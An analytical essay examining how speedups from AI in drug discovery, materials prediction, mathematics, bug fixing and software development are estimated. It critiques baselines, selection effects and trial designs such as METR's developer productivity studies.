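A larger survey, Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, appeared at the 2026 annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology and covered the industry as of December 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that it counted 117 drugs from 63 companies, and that 60 of the drugs had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. These figures don't show how many drugs succeeded. The Phase 2 count is also lower than the ten in the 2024 analysis, even though the survey is later and larger, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

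Eight completed programmes are far too few to detect a realistic improvement. If the true Phase 2 success rate rose from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 190 completed programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

Counts of drugs in trials also depend on the definition. One tracker, Medspark, reported a sevenfold increase, from roughly two dozen in late 2023 to more than 173 in early 2026. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 67 still in trials in 2023, which would make the increase 2.6-fold.

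### Which drugs get counted, and when

A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the view of Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Suppose drugs against well-understood targets pass Phase 1 80% of the time and drugs against new targets 50% of the time. If 30% of the industry's drugs have well-understood targets, its overall rate is 59%. If 80% of the AI companies' drugs have them, their rate is 74%, even if AI has no effect on any drug's chances.

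The same preference would shorten the time to a candidate, because a team with a well-known target can skip the search for a target and start from published molecules. Insilico's programmes include such well-known targets as GLP-1R, the receptor targeted by the weight-loss drug semaglutide, and the cancer targets KRAS and CDK4. Drugs repurposed with AI have an even larger advantage in Phase 1, since many of them have already passed safety tests in people.

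The mix of diseases probably makes AI-discovered drugs look worse against the industry average. About half of the studies in the 2024 analysis were in cancer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts a cancer drug's chance of getting through all three phases at less than 5%, while the figure for all diseases, from Phase 1 to approval, is about 10%. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with others for the same disease and with equally well-known targets.

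Dropped programmes can also go uncounted. Sumitomo abandoned DSP-1181 after Phase 1 and disclosed this quietly in January 2022, two years after announcing its record time. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug failed to meet the study's criteria, while *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that its safety profile was good. Other programmes end for reasons that are hard to classify. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318, an immune-system drug from Exscientia, as part of a cost-cutting plan in 2025. Leaving out such business decisions gives a higher success rate than counting them as failures.

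A few uncounted failures would lower the Phase 2 rate considerably. With five more, the rate would be 4 of 15, or 27%. The Phase 1 rate is less sensitive, since it would take nine uncounted failures to bring it below 65%, the top of the historical range.

Recent programmes cause a different problem, because the slower ones have not yet reached a candidate. Suppose a company starts ten programmes together. Five reach a candidate after 1.5 years, and the other five will need 5 years. Three years after the start, the average for the five that have reached a candidate is 1.5 years, a threefold speedup over the 4.5-year benchmark. Two years later, when all ten have reached one, the average is 3.25 years and the speedup is 1.4-fold.

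Insilico's average may be too short because it leaves out programmes that haven't finished. Its candidates date from the past six years, and a programme that started in 2023 and needed 4.5 years wouldn't enter the average until 2027. The usual remedy is survival analysis, which treats each unfinished programme as taking at least as long as it has run so far. This requires a start date for every programme, including abandoned ones, and Insilico's published average doesn't include those dates.

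A success rate calculated from known trial results can be too low or too high. Suppose 20 drugs enter Phase 2, and 8 will succeed after 30 months. Of the 12 that will fail, 6 stop after a year and 6 run the full 30 months. After two years, with 14 trials still running, the known results are six failures and no successes, so the apparent success rate is 0%. But if companies announce their successes promptly and don't disclose six of the failures, the apparent rate after 30 months is 8 of 14, or 57%, when the true rate is 40%.

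Results can change after a programme appears to have succeeded. In Phase 2, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose of REC-994, Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, compared with 28% of those on placebo. A count made then could have recorded a success, but Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others.

### A faster start to a long process

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, and discovery accounts for four of them. Halving the discovery time would cut the total to ten years, making development 1.2 times as fast.

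With the stage lengths given earlier, cutting discovery from 4.5 years to 15 months, the middle of Insilico's range, shortens the total from 13.5 years to 10.25, a speedup of 1.3. If discovery took no time, the other stages would still take nine years, and the speedup would be 1.5. Getting a drug three years sooner would matter to patients with a fatal disease, but "three times as fast" describes only discovery.

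Insilico's listing document cites studies suggesting that AI could cut time and costs by as much as half in the preclinical and clinical stages. Halving the whole 13.5 years would save 6.75 years. Eliminating discovery and preclinical tests would save only 5.5 years, so at least 1.25 years would have to come from trials and approval, where AI has produced the fewest results so far.

Faster discovery might instead raise throughput, since the same chemists could produce more candidates a year. But each candidate needs its own trials, and about nine in ten candidates that enter Phase 1 never win approval. Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 60% would yield 50% more approvals from the same number of Phase 1 trials, if the Phase 3 success rate stayed the same. That would probably increase the supply of new drugs more than another cut in discovery time would.

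### Sixty years of falling productivity

In 2012 Scannell and colleagues described a long decline in the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending. They called it Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new ways to test drugs, summarises the decline as about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation, with approvals per billion dollars halving roughly every nine years since 1950.

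During those decades, chemists gained machines that made and screened compounds far faster than people could by hand, and the cost of reading DNA fell sharply. These faster early steps didn't prevent the decline, though they may have slowed it. This history is therefore a reason for caution about AI, but it doesn't show that faster discovery is useless.

The decline seems to have stopped before AI could have contributed much. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 article that Scannell also co-wrote, dated the turnaround to around 2010. *The endless frontier*, an analysis of more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017, found that failure rates had been falling in every phase of human trials and that companies were identifying failures sooner. Its data end more than two years before DSP-1181 entered trials.

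Using Eroom's law as a baseline can exaggerate AI's effect. If drug R&D productivity had kept halving every nine years after 2010, it would have fallen to 29% of its 2010 level by 2026. An industry whose productivity had not changed since 2010 would therefore be 3.4 times as productive as the trend predicts, without any help from AI.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. It blocks a protein called TNIK. Insilico used AI both to identify that target and to design the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug's Phase 2a trial in China, which mainly tested safety. In the trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

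The trial also measured lung capacity as the volume of air a patient could forcibly breathe out. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo. This is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The 98.4 ml gain also comes from the best of three doses, so it is another best case. Only 67% of patients on that dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems.

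Phase 3 began in September 2026, when a hospital in Beijing gave the drug to the first patient. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity.

Insilico Medicine (2026) calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it is depends on the definition. Generate:Biomedicines started a Phase 3 trial of an asthma antibody engineered with AI in December 2025. By then, pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* had described zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, as AI-designed and already successful in Phase 3.

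Rentosertib is far enough along to compare most of its timeline with the industry benchmark. It entered human trials in December 2021, according to Insilico's listing document. The table below assumes the benchmark's four years for Phase 3 and approval.

| Interval | Rentosertib | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Start of discovery to Phase 1 | under 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Phase 1 to first Phase 3 patient | 4.75 years | 4 years |
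| First Phase 3 patient to approval | 4 years (assumed) | 4 years |
| Total | about 11 years | 13.5 years |

The total time implies a speedup of about 1.2. All of the gain came before the first human trial. The drug then took nine months longer than the benchmark to get from that trial to Phase 3, and about two years of that period passed between the end of Phase 2a, in August 2024, and the first Phase 3 patient.

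Approval would replace the assumption in the table with a real date and show that a quickly designed molecule against a target chosen by AI can help patients. It would not show how long a team without AI would have needed to find an equally good drug, or how fast AI programmes usually are, since people are watching rentosertib because it got further than the others. If the drug fails, discovery will still have taken about 18 months, but the time saved will have brought patients no treatment. The trial can't reveal much about AI's speed either, because treatment lasts 52 weeks whoever designed the molecule.

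## Estimates of how long people would have taken: science and mathematics

Drug developers can compare a new programme with many older ones. Many claims about AI in science lack such a record because nobody has done the same work without AI, so the baseline is an estimate of how long people would have taken.

People usually make these estimates by multiplying the number of items an AI system produced by the time a person needs for one, asking an expert to guess, or using the number of years a problem has been open. Each method can give an answer in years or centuries for work that nobody would have done without AI.

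### Eight hundred years of crystals

GNoME is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts which crystals are stable. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, describe its 2.2 million new crystals as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They give no calculation, but they credit computational methods with 28,000 new materials over the previous decade, and at that rate of 2,800 a year, 2.2 million would take 786 years.

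If that is where the figure comes from, the baseline is the output of older software. The 28,000 materials were also predictions, so the 800 years are years of adding entries to databases. A reader could easily mistake them for years of laboratory work, since the same announcement mentions that each new crystal can take months of experiments.

The calculation also mixes two kinds of count. A crystal is stable if it would not break down into other compounds with lower energy. All 2.2 million are stable when compared with the crystals known before GNoME, but only 380,000 are stable when the comparison includes GNoME's own predictions. The 28,000 appears to be the stricter count, so the comparable estimate is 380,000 ÷ 2,800 per year, or about 136 years.

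Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found further entries to remove. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in tiny amounts, and another 23,529 contain the highly radioactive elements technetium, neptunium or plutonium.

| Crystals counted | Number | Years at 2,800 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 2.2 million | 786 |
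| Still stable when compared with one another | 380,000 | 136 |
| The same, without the six radioactive elements | 343,000 | 123 |

Their main objection was that the crystals were not very new. They picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a structure chemists already knew. The entries usually looked new because GNoME's calculations describe matter at absolute zero, where similar atoms, such as terbium and samarium, can each occupy their own positions. At the temperatures where chemists make compounds, such atoms mix, and the "new" crystal becomes a variant of a known one. Ten entries is a small sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval allows up to 31% of the database, more than 100,000 crystals, to have new structures.

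Later calculations support the point about mixing. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examined 23 GNoME entries with similar elements and found that rearranging the atoms of those elements required almost no energy in 18 of them. This was not true of any of the ten crystals from experiments. But the 23 entries had already failed a plausibility test, so 18 in 23 is not an estimate for the whole database.

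Other tests make GNoME look highly original. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) checked 5,000 entries and found that only 3.6% used a set of elements found in any experimental compound recorded since 1980. The arrangements of atoms were mostly ordinary, so the novelty lay in which elements filled them. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) points out that the same crystal can be new by one criterion and known by another. Anyone who multiplies the number of new crystals by the time each would have taken must therefore choose a criterion first.

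Predicted crystals may also be impossible to make. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Most did not form as predicted, and only three were new to the literature and formed an ordered, predicted structure. The team used only one method, melting the ingredients together with an electric arc, so some of the other compounds might form by a different method.

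Applying that 9% success rate to GNoME alone would be wrong, because the 34 compounds came from three databases, two of which also supplied the older predictions in GNoME's baseline. If both sets of predictions fail equally often, the estimate of 136 years does not change.

Merchant and Cubuk offered two pieces of evidence that the crystals were real, one of which was a robotic laboratory that had reportedly made 41 new materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that other chemists later re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 were new, and that the laboratory's team then revised its count to 36 and explained that "new" had meant new to its prediction software.

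The other was that outside researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals. This is good evidence that some of the predictions were right. It also shows that people would have made these 736 without GNoME, since the researchers worked independently of it.

For the rest, nobody would have spent centuries compiling the list. Chemists without GNoME would have worked from a shorter one, which can still be very good. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a team that predicted compounds within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 it attempted. A fairer measure of acceleration would compare how many useful new materials a year of laboratory work yields from GNoME's list and from a list like that one.

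### Six months of research in twelve hours

Kosmos, an AI agent from Edison Scientific, works for up to 12 hours on a given dataset and research question. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. According to the paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), one run does about six months of a scientist's work.

They estimated this in two ways. The first was to assume 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for an analysis and 174 working hours in a month:

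(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) ÷ 174 = 707 ÷ 174 = 4.1 months

More than half of those hours are for reading, but few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to analyse one dataset. They would skim abstracts, ask a colleague, and drop most lines of inquiry early.

| What a scientist would do | Hours | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1,500 papers, run 166 analyses | 707 | 4.1 |
| Read 150 papers, run 166 analyses | 370 | 2.1 |
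| Read 150 papers, run 83 analyses | 204 | 1.2 |

The lower rows are invented, but the top row also relies on an invented assumption, that a person would work through the same list of tasks as the software. Counting items this way rewards inefficiency, because the estimate of human time saved would fall if a new version of Kosmos reached the same findings after reading half as many papers.

For the second estimate, Mitchener and colleagues asked seven collaborating academic groups how long the findings would have taken. The average was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 and a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 8.4 months. This method avoids the problem with unread papers because it starts from the findings. However, the confidence interval reflects only how much the groups disagreed. People's guesses about time saved can be far off, and if all seven groups overestimated for the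 same reason, asking more groups would not help.

In working hours, the two estimates imply speedups of 59 and 89 times over a 12-hour run. In calendar time, going from six months to half a day is a speedup of about 370 times. None of these figures includes the time needed to check the results, which Mitchener and colleagues describe as considerable.

Scientists who evaluated 102 statements from three Kosmos reports found 79% of them accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted results. A typical report makes 75 to 100 claims, so 15 to 21 would be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. If checking each claim took two hours, as long as an analysis takes, checking them all would add 150 to 200 hours. The speedup would still be large, between 3 and 7.

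Three of the seven discoveries in the paper reproduced findings that people had already made. For those three, the groups could look up how long the original analysis took. That would be a much better baseline than a guess, and it would show how accurate the guesses were.

### Four years of bug fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the engineer who oversaw the work estimated a person would have needed four years.

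Four years is about 8,350 working hours, or a little over ten hours per fix. That is believable for an unfamiliar bug in someone else's code, but less so as an average over 800 similar bugs, since a person would get faster with practice.

Anthropic presents the fixes as an example of work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". If so, AI didn't save anyone four years, because without it the software would still have the errors. The gain is the value of fixing them.

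A person might also have done only part of the job. Suppose 40 of the 800 bugs caused 90% of the errors. An engineer who fixed those first, at ten hours each, would have removed most of the problem in ten weeks and then moved on to something more useful. The other 760 fixes account for nearly all of the four years but only a tenth of the benefit.

A less striking case from the same article has a firmer counterfactual because it involved a problem that somebody would certainly have had to fix. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days, which makes the speedup 8 to 12 times if a working day has eight hours.

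### What the age of a problem measures

In mathematics, people usually estimate human effort by the number of years a problem has been open. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that this number can grow slightly faster than n, and conjectured that it never grows as fast as n^(1 + δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements in which it does. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

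The problem was open for 80 years, but mathematicians worked on it only now and then. No one recorded their total effort, which could be hundreds of person-years or far fewer. If the model took a day, dividing 80 years by one day would give a speedup of 29,000, but this would not compare the model's working time with theirs.

Erdős posed a related problem in the same 1946 paper, about how many different distances n points must produce. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch compares the histories of the two problems in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Many papers made steady progress on the related problem, and two mathematicians almost solved it in 2011, while the unit distance problem saw little progress after 1984. The two problems are the same age, so we can't judge from age alone how much work went into each or how close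 people were to an answer.

The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon said that every mathematician in the field had thought about the unit distance problem. But most believed that Erdős's conjecture was right, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. The model's counterexample also relied on algebraic number theory, which is not a standard tool in this kind of geometry. People may therefore have put little effort into the approach that worked.

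People are sometimes wrong even about how long a problem stayed open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two enthusiasts announced at Christmas 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

### How many problems were tried

OpenAI found the unit distance result while testing its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its announcement doesn't give the collection's size. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions of this kind "a numerator without a denominator".

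On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten more problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that each result cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not reveal how many failures it had also paid for. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that there were some. If the company had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each, the cost per success would have been $20,000.

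Google DeepMind has published how many problems its teams attempted as well as how many they solved. According to Quanta Magazine, a team in January 2026 tried 700 Erdős problems, solved four (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another team reported solving 9 of 353 (2.5%). Adamczewski and Bloom add that these nine solutions covered seven problems, only four of which the AI had unambiguously settled.

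Leaving out the number of problems an AI attempted makes it look more reliable and cheaper than it is, but does not affect whether its proofs are valid. To judge acceleration, it is more useful to know how many such problems people used to solve in the same length of time.

### How often problems fell before

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists more than 1,200 Erdős problems. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or 5.6 a month. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 171 such changes from October 2025 to September 2026, or 14 a month, which is 2.6 times the earlier rate.

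This comparison has faults in both directions. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, which drew many new volunteers, and some of the changes in both periods record old proofs that someone had rediscovered. In the other direction, the site's records lag behind events. They show no problems newly solved in the first half of October 2026, the month OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. The count also gives an obscure question that nobody had tried the same weight as the unit distance conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until the website revived them, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

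A list of hard problems fixed in advance avoids most of these faults. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting open problems on his site for a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. AI systems had to settle each problem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the first test, five models each had a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none.

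By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's October release.

The best available historical rate comes from Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The survey collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that they fall with a half-life of about 117 years. The chance that a given conjecture falls within t years is therefore:

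1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 117)

Over three months, that is 0.15%, so people would have been expected to solve 68 × 0.0015, or about 0.1, of Bloom's problems. The actual number was 17, 170 times as many.

By the same formula, a notable conjecture has a 62% chance of staying open for 80 years. A constant half-life also implies that an old conjecture is no more likely to be resolved next year than a new one, so knowing that a conjecture has been open for 80 years is almost no help in estimating how much longer people would have needed.

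Bergal warns that the half-life could be well off, because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone solved, and because hard ones become famous. Erdős problems may also be easier than the conjectures on Wikipedia. But suppose that the historical rate were 50 times higher, so that people would have solved five of the 68 in three months. Seventeen or more would still happen by chance only about once in 50,000 tries, if the problems fell independently. (They are not fully independent, since seven of them concern the same kind of set and one idea might settle several.)

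### When a crude baseline is enough

For the hardest problems, any plausible historical rate leads to the conclusion that AI accelerated mathematics in 2026, so that conclusion doesn't depend on a good estimate of how long people would have taken.

The results outside Bloom's list support it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, had been open since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. Complexity theorists had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis,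 which was posed in 1859, also appeared that month.

The unit distance result was easier to dismiss as luck in May than six months later, when two famous conjectures, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, had been proved true. Gasarch raised the possibility that it was a "perfect storm" of a kind that might not recur for a while, because the tools already existed and the answer was a counterexample. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also thought that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would have been mathematically richer.

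There are also a few direct comparisons with experts. According to The Decoder, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which he had already spent considerable time. The time he spent is a lower limit on the time he would have needed, so it is better evidence than how long a problem has been open, but these are cases he found memorable and may not be typical.

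The size and duration of the speedup remain uncertain. A new tool can clear a backlog quickly and then slow down once it has solved the problems within its reach. If a quarter of Bloom's list was settled in three months because those 17 problems suited AI, the next quarter may take much longer. Estimating a stable rate would require several rounds of new problems, all chosen before anyone had tried to solve them. The 170-fold figure also applies only to settling questions that people had already posed, which is one part of a mathematician's work.

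### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than discoveries, and their numbers have risen. STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. Because the earlier numbers were flat, extending the trend from before the AI surge gives about 800 again for 2027. The listed submissions were 2.1 times that.

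STOC changed its rules in the same year, which is a confounder. Authors can submit at most five papers, their names and submissions are public, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. These rules should mostly discourage submissions, so the increase might have been larger without them. Other changes could have raised the number, such as authors sending STOC work that they would previously have sent elsewhere.

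Even if submissions truly doubled, that would not mean that results doubled. The programme committee said it introduced the rules because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The number of papers that later work builds on would be a better measure, but it takes years to collect.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and its papers engaged less with one another.

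*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked the abstracts of about two million preprints for signs of machine-written text. After researchers began to use language models, their output rose by about a third on the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, and by more than half on the servers for biology and social science. Polished writing also stopped being a sign of quality in papers written with a language model, where more complex language went with a lower chance of publication in a journal, the reverse of the usual pattern.

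The threefold figure comes from comparing users of AI with other scientists, who may already have had smaller laboratories, less money or less ambition. The second study compares authors with their own earlier output, which removes much of that selection effect and may be one reason its gains are so much smaller. The two studies also cover different tools, since Hao and colleagues include decades of machine learning. Neither study assigned AI to scientists at random, and an author may take up a language model because several papers are nearly ready.

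### A study with no reliable data

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to solve most of these problems. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, where teams with the tool could be compared with teams without it. The Decoder gives the main results as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

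The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings, according to Futurism, though no journal had published the paper. Economists had been looking for this kind of evidence from real laboratories, with a comparison group and counts of results from discovery through to product.

MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, said they were speaking publicly because it was already influencing projections about AI and science.

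MIT had begun a confidential review in early February, but readers outside the university did not know about it for three months. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists, among its items on the affair, a Congressional Research Service report dated 27 March 2025 on how generative AI is changing work. By the time MIT commented publicly, the 44% figure had been circulating for about six months, and anyone who had built a forecast on it had to find every place they had used it.

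## Comparing work with and without AI at the same time

The paper that MIT disowned described a good design, in which some teams used AI while others at the same company did not. A busier year, a new data system or a change in reporting rules would affect both groups alike, so its effect would mostly cancel out, unlike in a comparison with an earlier period.

People who use AI may still differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a company's developers finish 12 tasks a week, the other half finish 8, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80% of the faster half and 20% of the slower half use AI, users average 11.2 tasks and non-users 8.8. AI then appears to make developers 1.27 times as fast.

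If people are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the two groups initially differ only by chance, and a confidence interval shows how much difference chance could produce. But random assignment doesn't control who agrees to take part, which tasks they bring, or whether they finish them. All three have caused problems in the best-known trials of AI and programming.

### Nineteen percent slower

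*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these trials, which the research organisation METR ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

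Listing the tasks before the draw made the measure hard to inflate. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which are batches of code submitted for review. AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces.

The trial measured the change in time:

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

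The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%. With only 246 tasks, random assignment can easily give one group harder work, so it helps to measure difficulty beforehand.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite result.

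| | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks randomly assigned to allow it, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown if they had noticed it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they kept using it and why the time seemed shorter. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the difference AI made. People have to judge that same difference when they estimate how long AI's work would have taken by hand.

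The 19% slowdown was measured in a setting that favoured the humans. The developers knew their projects intimately, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The AI models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were also far weaker than today's. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including these, but had too little data to confirm any one of them. They cite an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which people wrote a simple web server from scratch and AI cut the time by 56%. Both results could be right, since the tasks had little in common.

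### A second trial that became unreliable

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the design no longer worked well.

| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval | Speedup |
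|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both of the later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

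One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. In an invented example of how much this can matter, the developer has two such tasks and eight others that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight submitted | 40 | 36 | −10% | 1.11 |
| Two withheld | 40 | 4 | −90% | 10 |
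| All ten | 80 | 40 | −50% | 2 |

The trial would find that AI saves 10% of the time, even though it saves half the time across all ten tasks. Randomization can't correct this because the two missing tasks never enter the draw. METR says this selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but in this example leaving out a fifth of the tasks hides most of the gain.

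The speedup of 2 may also be too high because, without AI, the developer might have skipped the 20-hour tasks or done a simpler version of them. Some of the hours counted as saved would then never have been worked, like the four years of bug fixes that nobody would have made.

At least one participant in the first trial also withheld tasks. He wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he kept back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended work, where he thought AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown in that trial was therefore also measured on tasks people were willing to submit.

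Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose nine out of ten tasks take 2 hours without AI and the tenth takes 12, for an average of 3. If AI brings the average down to 2 hours, it saves a third of the time. But if the developer abandons the 12-hour task when AI is disallowed, the average without AI also becomes 2 hours, and the measured saving is zero.

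Time became harder to record when people ran several AI agents in parallel. Suppose a task takes an hour either by hand or with an agent, but a developer using the agent spends only 10 minutes on instructions and checks and does other work in between. The speedup is 1 if the developer records the full hour and 6 if they record only their own 10 minutes. The first figure describes latency, and the second is closer to the gain in throughput.

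The change from +19% to −18% does not measure the effect of a year's progress in AI, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, the pay was lower, and more people were withholding tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says that the new data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right about the direction of the effect, given the known selection and what participants told METR in interviews, but the trial provides very little evidence about its size.

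### What workers say they gain

In a survey published in May 2026, METR also asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders about their gains from AI. The median respondent claimed a threefold increase in speed. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4- and 2-fold, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value, because people spend more time on tasks that AI makes quick. Suppose a researcher spends half a day on her main experiment without AI, and the other half using AI to build charts ten times as fast as she could by hand. Doing the same work without AI would take her five and a half days, so she could truthfully report a speedup of 5.5. But if she wouldn't have made most of the charts by hand, the value of her day has risen far less.

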